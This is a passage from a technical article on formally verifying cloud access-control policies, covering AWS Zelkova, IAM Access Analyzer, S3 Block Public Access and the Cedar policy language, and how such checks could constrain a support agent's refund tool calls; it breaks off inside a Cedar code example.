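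For common properties, AWS supplies built-in checks, so customers don't have to write a boundary. AWS gives the example of an administrator who wants to keep one user out of a bucket and writes a statement that allows everyone except that user. The formula is short:

(Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::test-bucket") ∧ (Principal ≠ 11112222333)

It is true for nearly everybody in the world. To find such mistakes, Zelkova compares the policy with one that lets anonymous users in. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that uses Zelkova, warns the administrator that the bucket is public. An explicit deny statement for the one user fixes the problem.

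### The word that opens a queue

An example from Amazon's message-queue service, SQS, is harder to spot. The owner of a queue wants it to accept messages from one source only, called `mytopic`. Backes and colleagues give two policies that allow anyone to send a message under a condition. In one policy the condition is

`ArnEquals, aws:sourceArn, mytopic`

and in the other it is

`ForAllValues:ArnEquals, aws:sourceArn, mytopic`

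(An ARN is AWS's unique name for a resource.) The version with `ForAllValues` sounds stricter, if anything, since it requires all of the request's source values to match. In fact, it lets anyone in the world send messages to the queue. Their formulas are

sourceExists ∧ source = "mytopic"

sourceExists ⇒ source = "mytopic"

and they differ only when the request has no source value. Then the version with `ForAllValues` is true, in the same way that "all my children are doctors" is true of somebody with no children. Zelkova's built-in check correctly marks this policy as open to the world and the other as not. A script that searched the text for `mytopic` would find it in both.

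AWS now warns customers in *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* that `ForAllValues` in an allow statement can be "overly permissive" if a key is unexpectedly missing, and it recommends adding a second condition that the key must exist. That condition puts "sourceExists" back into the formula, joined by "and", so the statement no longer allows requests that lack the key.

### Hard in theory, fast in practice

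Wildcards make policy comparison very hard in the worst case. To compare two policies, a solver may have to check whether every file name that matches one set of patterns also matches another. For regular expressions this is the inclusion problem, which *Complexity of conjunctive regular path query homomorphisms* (2023) lists as PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (as its square or cube, say). A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and no known algorithm solves every case of one in polynomial time. According to Backes and colleagues, AWS's two wildcards are enough to make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete.

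The small pattern `*a???` illustrates the difficulty. It matches any string whose fourth character from the end is an `a`. A program that reads the string once from left to right can't detect the end in advance, so it has to store which of the last four characters were `a`, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. Each additional `?` doubles that number, so a pattern with twenty question marks has about two million.

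AWS built Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that converts each regular expression into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one character at a time. This gives a complete procedure for questions about regular expressions, including the kind of question about `ab*b*b*b` that Z3 and CVC4 failed on. However, a few patterns could produce enormous machines.

Real policies rarely contain such patterns. Backes and colleagues measured a million randomly selected policy questions, and Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time it took to read the policies and translate them. It runs Z3, CVC4 and Z3Automata in parallel and returns the first answer. For a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable checks, they also counted how often each solver was the fastest:

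| Result of the check | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Satisfiable | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3 finished first about 96% of the time. Z3Automata never finished first on an unsatisfiable check. Backes and colleagues explain that, in their experience, when no request can satisfy a formula, the contradiction is always in the simple constraints. For example, the formula may require the file to be both `Exam.pdf` and `Answer.pdf`. Z3 or CVC4 can find this contradiction quickly without working through the complicated patterns. When a request can satisfy the formula, the solver has to satisfy all the constraints, including the complicated ones, and Z3Automata sometimes finishes first.

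A win rate of 525 in a million hardly seems worth the trouble of building a solver. But in many of those cases Z3 and CVC4 would never have finished, and Zelkova already received between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day in 2018. (Dunham, in *Zelkova*, a talk about running the service five years after its launch, put the load at over a billion solver queries a day.)

These timings are for policies that AWS's customers and its own security tools submitted. They don't rule out a policy that is slow to analyze, and someone could probably write one on purpose.

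If no solver finishes in time, or if the policy contains something that Zelkova cannot translate, Zelkova returns "unknown". The policy could then be safe or open to everyone, and the software that called Zelkova has to handle this result. Blocking the policy will sometimes inconvenience a customer whose policy was safe, but accepting it gives up the guarantee that the check was meant to provide.

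### When several policies apply

Zelkova's formula describes one policy at a time, but several policies can apply to the same AWS request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) shows why it isn't enough to analyse each policy separately and combine the answers. Suppose Ace, a role (a kind of AWS identity) in account 111, tries to read a file in the Photo bucket, which belongs to account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111, and Ace's own policy allows Ace to read the bucket. AWS grants the request because account 222 has given access to account 111, which has passed it on to Ace.

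Zelkova would find that Ace's policy allows the request and that the bucket's policy does not, since the bucket's policy names account 111 and not Ace. Joining the two answers with "and" would wrongly imply that Ace could not read the photos. Joining them with "or" would give the wrong result if the bucket had no policy, because Ace's policy would still allow the request but AWS would refuse it.

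Barnett and colleagues therefore built a second tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, on top of Zelkova. It evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111, then combines the results the way AWS's real authorization engine does. In a sample of a million requests, it answered 99% within 349 milliseconds.

They also tested whether their formulas agreed with the engine. They generated about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests and ran them through three programs: their model, the real engine, and a simple program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine agreed every time. The program based on the documentation gave wrong answers in two unusual situations, and AWS improved the documentation as a result.

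A proof about a policy covers every possible request, but the evidence that the formula matches the engine comes from tests. Barnett and colleagues chose tests to cover all the ways policies of different types can combine. They did not retest how the engine interprets each individual policy, relying instead on Zelkova, which had been in production for over seven years.

### What the method depends on

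AWS's policy language has no loops and no lists that grow during evaluation, so Zelkova can translate a policy directly into a formula with one part for each statement. Conditions can compare numbers but can't add or multiply them, or measure the length of a string. Unlike Rego, the language therefore avoids many of the problems that are hardest for solvers.

The principal, action, resource and context keep the same values while the engine decides a request, so the formula needs only one variable for each. A formula that described a series of refunds and a running total would need a new copy of the variables for every step, and somebody would have to decide how many steps to include.

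The request also has a fixed format. AWS documents the actions that users can perform on its services' resources and the condition keys that a request may contain. The possible variables in a Zelkova formula are therefore known before any request arrives. An agent's tool, by contrast, takes whatever arguments its developer chose.

Finally, the user has to be able to write the property in the policy language. "Nobody reads these files from outside the university" concerns one request at a time, so it fits into a boundary policy. The shop's Rule 3 doesn't fit, because it concerns two calls and a boundary policy describes only one request. Rule 4 doesn't fit either, because it depends on where data goes after somebody has read it. Eight years after the Zelkova paper, *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) found no earlier work that verified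 how information can flow under the policies that govern messages between internet-connected devices. If a policy lets a camera send messages to a channel and lets a visitor's phone read from that channel, the camera's data can reach the phone, even though no statement in the policy mentions both devices.

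## How Amazon made policy analysis usable without written specifications

Besides the policy, Zelkova needs a *specification*, a statement of what the policy should allow. The university's boundary policy is one example. AWS's engineers concluded that few customers would ever write one. A customer would have to work out which properties matter, express them precisely and interpret the result, all to get a single yes or no. Even a yes would not show that the specification was the right one. Microsoft had the same difficulty with Static Driver Verifier, which checks the software that controls printers and other devices, and had to supply specifications with the tool.

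Amazon avoided the need for written specifications by changing the question from "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?" The software answers with a list of *findings*, short statements about whom the policy lets in, and a person reads them and decides whether the policy should allow that access.

### Three findings from a three-statement policy

Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, a 2020 paper from the team behind Zelkova, explain how AWS produces the findings. Their example policy has three statements:

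- Allow requests from network `vpc-a` or network `vpc-b`.
- Allow requests from organisation `o-2`.
- Deny requests from network `vpc-b`, unless they come from organisation `o-1`.

Nobody could read a list of every request that the policy allows. But the policy mentions only two networks and two organisations, and it treats all the networks it doesn't mention alike. The same goes for organisations. So the algorithm extracts the four names from the policy and forms conditions such as "the network is `vpc-a`" and "the network is neither `vpc-a` nor `vpc-b`". (Logicians call such conditions *predicates*.) This leaves nine kinds of request, and Zelkova can decide each with one query:

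| | `o-1` | `o-2` | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vpc-a` | allow | allow | allow |
| `vpc-b` | allow | deny | deny |
| Any other network | deny | allow | deny |

Each of the five "allow" cells could be a separate finding, but the three in the top row would all mean the same thing. Real policies also have more fields, and each field multiplies the number of cells. Five fields with ten values each would give 100,000 cells.

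*Stratified predicate abstraction* avoids filling in the whole table by starting with the broadest possible finding and narrowing it only where necessary. For each candidate finding, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any request that fits the candidate but none of the narrower candidates below it. If so, it keeps the candidate as a finding; otherwise, it replaces the candidate with the narrower ones.

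The first candidate is "any network, any organisation". Zelkova looks for a request that satisfies

policy ∧ network ≠ vpc-a ∧ network ≠ vpc-b ∧ organisation ≠ o-1 ∧ organisation ≠ o-2

There is none, because such a request matches no allow statement. The algorithm therefore drops this candidate and tries four narrower ones:

- `vpc-a`, any organisation. The policy allows a request from `vpc-a` by an organisation it doesn't mention, so the algorithm keeps this finding.
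- `vpc-b`, any organisation. The deny statement blocks organisations the policy doesn't mention, so this candidate needs narrowing.
- Any network, `o-1`. No allow statement matches `o-1` on a network the policy doesn't mention, so this one needs narrowing too.
- Any network, `o-2`. The second statement allows it, so the algorithm keeps this finding.

Narrowing the two rejected candidates produces three combinations. The findings already kept cover two of them, `vpc-a` with `o-1` and `vpc-b` with `o-2`, so the algorithm skips those. It asks Zelkova about the third, `vpc-b` with `o-1`, and the policy allows it. After six queries, the customer sees three findings. A request can get in if

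- its network is `vpc-a`, or
- its organisation is `o-2`, or
- its network is `vpc-b` and its organisation is `o-1`.

The second finding is slightly too broad because it includes requests from `o-2` on `vpc-b`, which the policy denies. An exact version would read "its organisation is `o-2` and its network is not `vpc-b`". AWS left out negations because they make findings harder for people to judge. The error is on the safe side because the findings always cover every request the policy allows, so a customer who approves all three has approved everything the policy permits. Backes and colleagues also prove that every finding contains at least one request that the policy allows.

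To test the algorithm, Backes and colleagues randomly selected 1,387 policies in use and discarded those with fewer than ten possible findings, which left 165. For 64% of these, the algorithm returned at most a fifth of the possible findings. It had to query 22% of the possible findings for the median policy, and all of them for 15% of the policies. Each finding took less than 430 milliseconds, except for one policy that needed about 2.3 seconds per finding. Backes and colleagues did not measure how well people judge the findings, although the method depends on people to do so.

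### Access from outside a zone of trust

AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer, which runs this algorithm, in December 2019. A complete list of who can read a company's files would consist mostly of its own staff, so the customer only has to specify a *zone of trust*, which is either a single AWS account or a whole organisation with all its accounts. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the tool then reports each resource policy that gives access to somebody outside the zone. AWS's engineers needed a couple of years to arrive at the idea of a zone of trust.

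Access Analyzer shows customers findings and never formulas. Each finding lists the resource, the outsider who can access it, and what the outsider may do. If the access is intended, the customer archives the finding. If not, the customer edits the policy, and Access Analyzer runs again and removes the finding from the active list. It also repeats the analysis periodically in case it missed a change.

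Large organisations have too many findings about intended access to archive by hand, so AWS lets them write rules that archive matching findings automatically. Each rule is a small specification, but it is easier to write than one from scratch because the customer is looking at a real case. However, a rule that is too broad will also hide unintended access.

By design, Access Analyzer's external check does not report access from within the zone of trust. For example, it reports nothing if the payroll team shares its bucket with the marketing team's account in the same organisation. Since June 2025, a second kind of analysis can list the users and roles inside an organisation that can reach its most important resources (AWS, 2025). To do this, it must combine the policies on the resource, the user or role, and the organisation.

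One of Amazon's security teams uses the multi-policy tool by Barnett and colleagues to list everyone who can reach customers' payment and health records. Another team uses it to check proposed changes to organisation-wide limits, both for new access that nobody should have and for the loss of access that an application needs.

The security team had previously combined several policies and passed the result to Zelkova. On 3,819 of the team's requests, the new tool gave the same answers as the old method and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team still switched, because Barnett and colleagues had tested their model against the real authorization engine and it covered more types of policy. Barnett and colleagues named customer audits of "who has access to what" as their next step, so the 2025 feature may well use the same model.

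The third ready-made question in Access Analyzer is which permissions nobody has used within a chosen period. AWS answers it by comparing what a policy allows with a record of what people did.

### Who counts as the public

S3 Block Public Access can reject any new policy that would make a storage bucket public, and the customer doesn't even have to specify a zone of trust. AWS has turned it on for all new buckets since April 2023. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains that the software infers from the policy itself whom the customer trusts, then checks whether the policy gives anyone else access.

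Only some things in a policy can be a basis for trust, so this is less circular than it sounds. A customer can meaningfully trust account 111122223333 because somebody owns and controls it, but nobody owns the first name Andrew. A policy that admits everyone named Andrew is therefore public, unless it admits only the Andrews in account 111122223333.

In a more surprising example from AWS, a policy is public even though it admits only users who are called Alice, work in the finance department, belong to some AWS organisation, log in with two factors, use an encrypted connection and come from the private address 10.20.30.40. A stranger can open an AWS account, create a user called Alice, label her "finance", set up an organisation and a private network, and give a machine on that network the required address. By contrast, a policy that admits everyone in one named organisation is not public,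 even if the organisation has hundreds of thousands of users.

AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* lists the values that count as trustworthy, including accounts, organisations and private networks, and these values must be fixed. A policy that names the network `vpc-91237329` passes, but one that accepts `vpc-*` is public because every network's name matches the pattern.

The two AWS tools can classify the same bucket differently. If a policy lets everyone perform an action that S3 doesn't support, Access Analyzer may not treat the bucket as public, but Block Public Access does, because AWS might support the action later.

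Address ranges are harder to classify than account numbers, because an account number identifies one customer while a range can contain any number of machines. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, point out that one company may own a whole /8 block of 16,777,216 addresses and have good reason to trust it. But IPv4 has only 256 such blocks, so a policy that lists enough of them is open to the entire internet. After talking to customers, AWS set the threshold at the size of one /8 block and treats any policy that admits more addresses as public.

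So a bucket open to 16,777,216 addresses can be private, but one more address makes it public. The check counts addresses regardless of who owns them, so a /8 block that an internet provider has divided among millions of households would pass just as a company's own block would.

Checking the limit is awkward, because a solver looks for one solution and AWS needs to know how many addresses have one. D’Antoni and colleagues solve this by grouping addresses that the policy treats alike. Their example policy comes down to three statements once the software has removed a fourth that admits only a trusted account:

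- Allow users called Alice from addresses starting with 14 or 15.
- Allow users called Bob from addresses starting with 20 or 21.
- Deny everyone from addresses starting with 14.

This gives three groups. Addresses starting with 14 form one group of 2²⁴, those starting with 15 form another of 2²⁴, and those starting with 20 or 21 form a group of 2²⁵. The solver has to test only one address from each group. If the policy allows that address for at least one request, the whole group counts towards the total:

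(2²⁴ if 14.0.0.0 is allowed) + (2²⁴ if 15.0.0.0 is allowed) + (2²⁵ if 20.0.0.0 is allowed) > 2²⁴

The policy denies the first group and allows the other two, for a total of 50,331,648 addresses, so it is public.

A second version of the formula needs no addition. The software works out in advance which groups would exceed the limit, and then asks the solver whether the policy allows all the groups in any of those combinations:

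20.0.0.0 is allowed ∨ (14.0.0.0 is allowed ∧ 15.0.0.0 is allowed)

This version is useful because one of Zelkova's newer solvers, NFA2SAT, handles text well but cannot do arithmetic.

### When the solver runs out of time

At a billion solver queries a day, even rare timeouts affect somebody. (The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* now gives that figure for a single solver, cvc5, across several Amazon products.)

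If no solver returns a result in time, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public. This is the sound choice, but it can lock out legitimate users. Under one of the feature's settings, S3 blocks all other customers' accounts from a bucket with a public policy, including accounts that the policy explicitly names. Partners could therefore lose access to a bucket whose owner had changed nothing, because a query that used to finish had timed out. Internet-connected devices also rely on these checks, and AWS's engineers give the example of a smart lock that no longer lets its owner into the house.

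For this reason AWS could not simply upgrade a solver. It wanted to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, partly because cvc5 could produce proofs. When a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, anyone can check the answer by trying the request it found. "Unsatisfiable" is the answer that declares a bucket safe, and without a proof the user has to trust the solver. (*Extending DRAT to SMT*, a later Amazon paper, presents a proof format that costs cvc5 much less time to produce than its other formats.)

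AWS compared the new solver with the old one, CVC4, on about 15,000 of Zelkova's slower queries, which took between 1 and 30 seconds, and stopped each run at 30 seconds. The new solver finished some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. After the developers fixed the cause of some timeouts, CVC4 was still twice as fast on many of the easier queries, which had taken about a second. Customers notice such a delay because Zelkova runs while they wait for S3 to accept a new policy.

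AWS ended up adding cvc5 and keeping CVC4, and it faced the same question again with the next version of cvc5. When the engineers also shuffled the order of the parts in each formula, which doesn't change its meaning, cvc5's running times varied more than CVC4's, and several queries timed out. Three years later, Barnett and colleagues still listed both solvers.

D’Antoni and colleagues give a later comparison, on 700,000 policies that contain network addresses and with a limit of three seconds. It shows how often each solver was the first to answer:

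| First to answer | Formula with addition | Formula without addition |
|---|---|---|
| No solver needed | 500,927 | 500,996 |
| cvc5 | 196,431 | 92,412 |
| NFA2SAT | cannot be used | 105,948 |
| CVC4 | 2,012 | 403 |
| Z3 | 622 | 241 |
| Nobody (timeout) | 13 | 7 |

By then cvc5 was far ahead of CVC4. Dropping the addition let NFA2SAT compete and cut the timeouts from 13 to 7, or about one in 100,000. The owners of those seven buckets would see them classed as public, regardless of what access their policies allowed.

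### Are the proofs necessary?

If more than 70% of these policies need no solver, as the first row of the table shows, perhaps the rest could do without one too. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker, a student who had worked on a simplified version of Zelkova, also warned that a verification is only as strong as its specification and that comparing two policies is a clumsy way to express a broad specification. The speaker still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, but with modest expectations.

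AWS's own results support part of this. In Backes and colleagues' sample, 1,222 of the 1,387 policies were simple enough to have fewer than ten possible findings. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues report in *Block Public Access* (2020) that their tool can usually confirm from the way a policy is written that it is not public, without calling a solver.

But that shortcut differs from the pattern searches customers write for themselves. The tool first reduces the policy to the part that could let in somebody untrusted, and if it can't settle that part by inspection, it calls a solver. A home-made script has no such fallback, and the person who wrote it may not know which policies need one. Nearly 200,000 of the 700,000 policies with network addresses went to a solver. Nobody seems to have published how many of those a careful script would get wrong, so the size of the benefit is unknown. However,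 *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025) notes that policy errors in cloud storage have already exposed the data of millions of customers.

Some evidence also comes from outside Amazon. Stedi, a company that stores and processes data for other businesses, wanted to prove that its employees could never read customers' data. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe how they used the published account of Zelkova to build a checker on Z3. The checker compares each role with a set of permissions, in this case reading and writing any file. The result is "allowed" if the role has all of these permissions, "prohibited" if it has none, and "inconclusive" if it has only some.

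Stedi expected three "allowed" roles and no "inconclusive" ones, but the checker found one inconclusive role. It could read every file, through the permission `s3:Get*`, but could not write any. A script that searched for the exact text `s3:GetObject` would have missed it, though a slightly better script would not. The case also supports the speaker's point about specifications, because Stedi had asked about reading and writing together, so a role that could read everything came back as "inconclusive". A finding worded "this role can read every file" would have been harder to overlook.

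The checker took at most 265 milliseconds on 90% of 1,000 generated policies, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds, and Jeon and colleagues had encountered other policies that took a minute or more. The checker also ignored conditions and the policies attached to resources, so it could not rule out access that a bucket's own policy granted. A small team can evidently build a useful analyser, but Amazon spent its effort on covering the whole policy language at a predictable speed. Since July 2024, AWS has also let customers check directly whether a policy grants public access, through a feature called Check No Public Access.

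### Ready-made questions for an agent

In April 2026, Software Engineering Daily (2026) interviewed Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, about specifying what agents may do in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. If few customers would write a specification for a storage bucket, few shops will write one in temporal logic for a support agent. AWS's ready-made questions have plausible counterparts that need much less work:

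| Question about a cloud resource | Question about the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Who outside the zone of trust has access? | To whom outside the company can the agent send anything? |
| Who inside the organisation has access? | Which agents and employees can issue a refund? |
| Which permissions has nobody used? | Which tools has the agent not called in three months? |
| Could a stranger meet every condition? | Could a customer meet every condition for a refund just by choosing what to write? |

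The last question may be the most valuable. Suppose the shop allows larger refunds if the call's `reason` argument is "damaged in transit". The model fills in that argument from the customer's message, so the customer controls it, much as a stranger can create a user called Alice. If the gateway takes the customer number from the login, the customer can't change it through the message. To check this automatically, the software would need a list of trustworthy fields like the one AWS keeps for S3. AWS could write one list for everyone because it defines the fields, but the shop would have to label the arguments of each tool.

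Findings would also have helped with the refund policy from the Open Policy Agent section, if somebody had translated it into a formula. The algorithm would extract the limit and the list of supervisors, then report that refunds are possible if the amount is below $500 or the user is a supervisor. The second finding reveals the exception that the text-searching script missed. The first finding is true and covers the refund of minus $50, but a busy reader would probably take "below $500" to mean between $0 and $500 and approve the finding.

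The question about outsiders has a similar weakness. The support agent should be able to email any customer, so the shop would archive the finding that it can. But that finding also covers an email that gives one customer another customer's home address.

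## Cedar: a policy language restricted so that it can be analysed

Zelkova's engineers had to work with AWS's existing policy language, including `ForAllValues`. AWS could choose which features to include in Cedar, the open-source language it later chose for its agent gateway. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists four aims: the language should express the rules that applications need, decide requests quickly, protect policy authors from their own mistakes, and allow precise analysis. The first aim conflicts with the others, because a feature that makes more rules possible may also be slow to run, easy to misuse or too hard for a solver to analyse.

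AWS's older language covers only AWS's own services. Cedar's users define their own principals, actions and resources, so the shop can write rules about refunds.

### Rule 1 in Cedar

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource
) when {
    context.amount > 0 && context.amount < 50000
};
```

The first word gives the rule's effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The brackets hold its scope, which can limit the rule to certain principals, actions and resources. This rule limits only the action. The conditions follow `when`. Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers, so the gateway has to send the amount in cents. (Cedar also has a decimal type, with comparison functions such as `lessThan`.)

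As in AWS's older language, a request needs at least one matching `permit` rule and no matching `forbid` rule. If employees use the refund tool too, the shop can keep trainees away from it:

```
forbid (
    principal in Team::"trainees",
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource
);
```

If somebody later writes a careless `permit` rule for all staff, trainees still can't issue refunds.

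Principals, actions, resources and groups are *entities* in Cedar. Entities can have attributes and can belong to other entities, forming a hierarchy. The word `in` also covers indirect membership. In TinyTodo, Cutler and colleagues' example to-do list application, each list has a group of readers. When an owner shares a list with the interns' team, the application adds the team to that group, so every intern can read the list.

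A *schema* lists the types of entity and the kinds of request that the application can make:

```
entity Team, Order;
entity Agent, Employee in [Team];
action process_refund appliesTo {
    principal: [Agent, Employee],
    resource: [Order],
    context: { amount: Long }
};
```

`Long` is a 64-bit whole number. Before the shop uses a policy, Cedar's *validator* can check it against the schema. It rejects misspelled attributes, invalid comparisons such as whether a number is less than a team, and rules that use an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. In the Open Policy Agent section, a developer renamed `amount` to `refund_amount` and a `deny` rule silently stopped working. If the developer makes that change in a Cedar schema, the validator rejects every rule that still refers to `amount`.

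Validation is optional, but skipping it is risky. Cedar's security guide explains that the engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. An ignored `forbid` rule can let through a request it should have stopped, while an ignored `permit` rule can at worst cause a legitimate refund to be refused.

### What the designers left out

| Left out | What the omission buys |
|---|---|
| General loops | Evaluation always ends, usually in time proportional to the size of the policy, and a policy translates into a formula of limited size |
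| Side effects, such as writing a file or contacting a server | The engine can evaluate the rules in any order, because no rule can affect another |
| State | The same request, data and policy always give the same decision, so a formula needs only one copy of each variable |
| Regular expressions | Nobody can slow the engine down with a costly pattern, and the solver has only `*` wildcards to deal with |
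| A "null" value for missing data | The validator can insist that a rule check for an optional attribute before using it |

Cedar does have a few built-in operations that search a set or the hierarchy, but an author can't write new ones.

An early version of Cedar could measure the length of a string. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the team's programs gave different lengths for the same string. Length can mean the number of bytes, of code points (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) or of characters a reader sees. A flag emoji, for example, has eight bytes and two code points but appears as one character. The team dropped the feature because it would confuse users more than it helped them.

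### From a policy to a formula

Zelkova treats the request as unknown. A Cedar decision also depends on stored data, such as who belongs to which team. Cedar's *symbolic compiler*, which translates policies into formulas, therefore treats that data as unknown too. A proof then covers every staff list the shop could have.

The compiler represents each attribute as a function from entities to values. The solver may choose any function it likes, provided that the same input always gives the same output. Membership becomes a function as well. If teams(x) is the set of all the teams that x belongs to, TinyTodo's condition that the principal is one of a list's readers becomes

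readers(resource) ∈ teams(principal)

This lets the solver consider data that can't occur. Cutler and colleagues consider, for example, a rule that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. Cedar doesn't allow circular membership, so no real data can satisfy the rule. But a solver that can choose any function will put each team in the other and report a false alarm.

The obvious remedy is to add a constraint that no team anywhere belongs to itself. But constraints about all possible teams make the problem undecidable, and solvers then time out or return "unknown". The compiler instead adds constraints only for the entities that the policy can refer to, in this case A and B:

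A ∉ teams(A)

B ∈ teams(A) ⇒ teams(B) ⊆ teams(A)

and the same two with A and B swapped. (⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second.) Now the false alarm disappears. If A is in B, the second constraint puts all of B's teams among A's teams. If B is also in A, then A is one of B's teams, so A belongs to itself, which the first constraint rules out.

Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this translation is sound and complete. It is also decidable, so an algorithm can always reach an answer, though perhaps slowly.

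Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, has since proved the result for the full language in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Zelkova's translation, by contrast, is sound but not complete. The Lean proofs took 505 hours to write, compared with 158 for the programs they describe, and writing them exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplifies formulas. Torlak also had to turn the solver's output into usable counterexamples. A solver defines teams(x) for infinitely many imaginary entities and may leave circular memberships among those that the policy never mentions. SymCert keeps the solver's memberships for the entities that matter, removes all others, and prints a finite example.

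The theorems assume that the solver is correct and that the data includes every entity the policy or the request refers to. Without the second assumption, almost any interesting property would fail, because a missing entity can cause an error in a rule, which the engine would then ignore. So if the gateway omits an order's record, the proof no longer applies.

The compiler uses the schema to determine whether `amount` is a number or text, and it rejects a policy that doesn't fit the schema. The result of an analysis can also depend on the schema. Cutler and colleagues merged two rules, one for writing to a code repository and one for triaging its issues, into a single rule with `action in [write, triage]`. The solver proved the merged rule equivalent to the original pair. The team then added a new action to the schema as a member of `write`. The original rules used `==`, which matches only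 the named action, but `in` also matches that action's members. The merged rule now allowed the new action and the original pair did not, although nobody had edited either policy.

### Timings

Across three example applications, checks of this kind took between 45 and 134 milliseconds to translate and solve (medians of 50 runs).

For evaluation, Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, an open-source engine that derives permissions from relationships such as "Alice is a viewer of this document". They wrote the same rules in all three languages for TinyTodo and for simplified versions of Google Drive and GitHub. For each size of data set, they generated 200 sets of data and 500 requests for each, and checked that the engines gave the same answers. They timed only the decision itself, with everything already in memory. For the Google Drive example, the median times in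 microseconds were:

| | 5 each of users, groups, documents and folders | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 |

Averaged over all sizes, Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, depending on the application.

Cedar's developers chose these tests, and all three applications depend on indirect membership, which is built into Cedar but which Rego has to compute with a graph search. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes the memberships beforehand, and that OpenFGA's developers intended its in-memory storage mainly for debugging. The difference hardly matters for the shop, because even Rego's slowest median is under a millisecond and a language model usually takes far longer to write the tool call.

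### Proofs about a model, tests of the engine

An analysis is of little use if the engine decides requests differently from the formula. To prevent this, Disselkoen and colleagues first wrote a model of Cedar in Lean. In 2024 it had 1,673 lines, about a tenth the length of the production Rust code. They proved that the model denies by default, that `forbid` always overrides `permit`, that the order of rules never matters, that evaluation always ends, and that a policy which passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a team. While writing the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which made it run forever on certain inputs.

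The proofs don't cover the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that tools for verifying Rust were not ready for a program like this. Instead, they test the code by generating millions of random policies, data sets and requests and running them through both the model and the Rust engine. If their results differ, at least one has a bug. The tests run every day, for six hours per property.

Random inputs tend to be useless because a random policy usually refers to attributes that don't exist. The generator therefore starts with a schema and creates data, policies and requests to fit it. About a third of the conditions it produced were still just "true" or "false", so the team had to add another generator.

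Testing found 21 bugs. In one, the Rust engine accepted network addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers, which the model rejected. But the tests missed the bug that made the validator run forever, because the inputs that trigger it are rare. They also missed an error in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that checks group membership. The team fixed that error before releasing the code.

So the proofs rule out mistakes in Cedar's design, such as a combination of rules in which `permit` overrides `forbid`, while the tests only make mistakes in the Rust code less likely. The same limit applies to the analysis service that AWS runs in production, because it is a Rust version of Torlak's Lean programs and AWS checks it against them with daily tests. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* instead generates the enforcement code from the specification and proves that the two match,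 but its language can express less than Cedar.

Even a policy engine without bugs would enforce a bad policy. Cedar's security guide describes an application that builds a rule by pasting a user's input into the rule's text. If an attacker enters `principal,action,resource); //`, the `//` turns the rest of the rule into a comment, and what remains permits everyone to do everything.

### The Cedar Analysis tools

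The open-source Cedar Analysis toolkit contains the symbolic compiler and a command-line program that uses it. The program can compare two policies, with the same four possible results as Zelkova. In an example from AWS, the users of a photo-sharing application may view their own photos and any public PNG or JPEG. A developer splits this long rule into three short ones: owners may view their photos, everyone may view PNGs and JPEGs, and a `forbid` rule stops anyone from viewing private files. The program reports that the new version is less permissive, because the `forbid` rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the exception for private files into the second rule makes the two versions equivalent.

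The program can also look for problems within one policy:

- A `permit` rule may be redundant because another rule already allows everything it allows. If the shop added a rule permitting refunds below $100, Rule 1 would make it redundant.
- A rule may have conditions that no request can meet, such as an amount both below $500 and above $600.
- A `forbid` rule may block everything that a `permit` rule allows.
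- The whole policy may deny every request of a certain kind.

When Torlak ran similar checks on eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers, three of them turned out to contain redundant rules.

A newer Cedar command-line tool (version 4.11.1) prints a counterexample when a property fails. Its `implies` command checks whether one policy allows only what another allows, so the shop can use it to check a policy against a boundary policy. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples from Cedar's symbolic compiler to correct policies written by a language model.

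The tool checks one combination of principal type, action and resource type at a time. It also ignores *templates*, which are rules with blanks for a principal or a resource that the application fills in when it grants access. It prints a warning about this, but a busy user could still take "VERIFIED" to cover permissions it didn't check.

### Rules 2 and 3

Cedar keeps no state, so it can't tell the afternoon's $300 refund from the morning's unless the gateway adds the history to the request. With two extra facts in the context, a single `permit` rule can enforce Rules 1, 2 and 3:

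```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource
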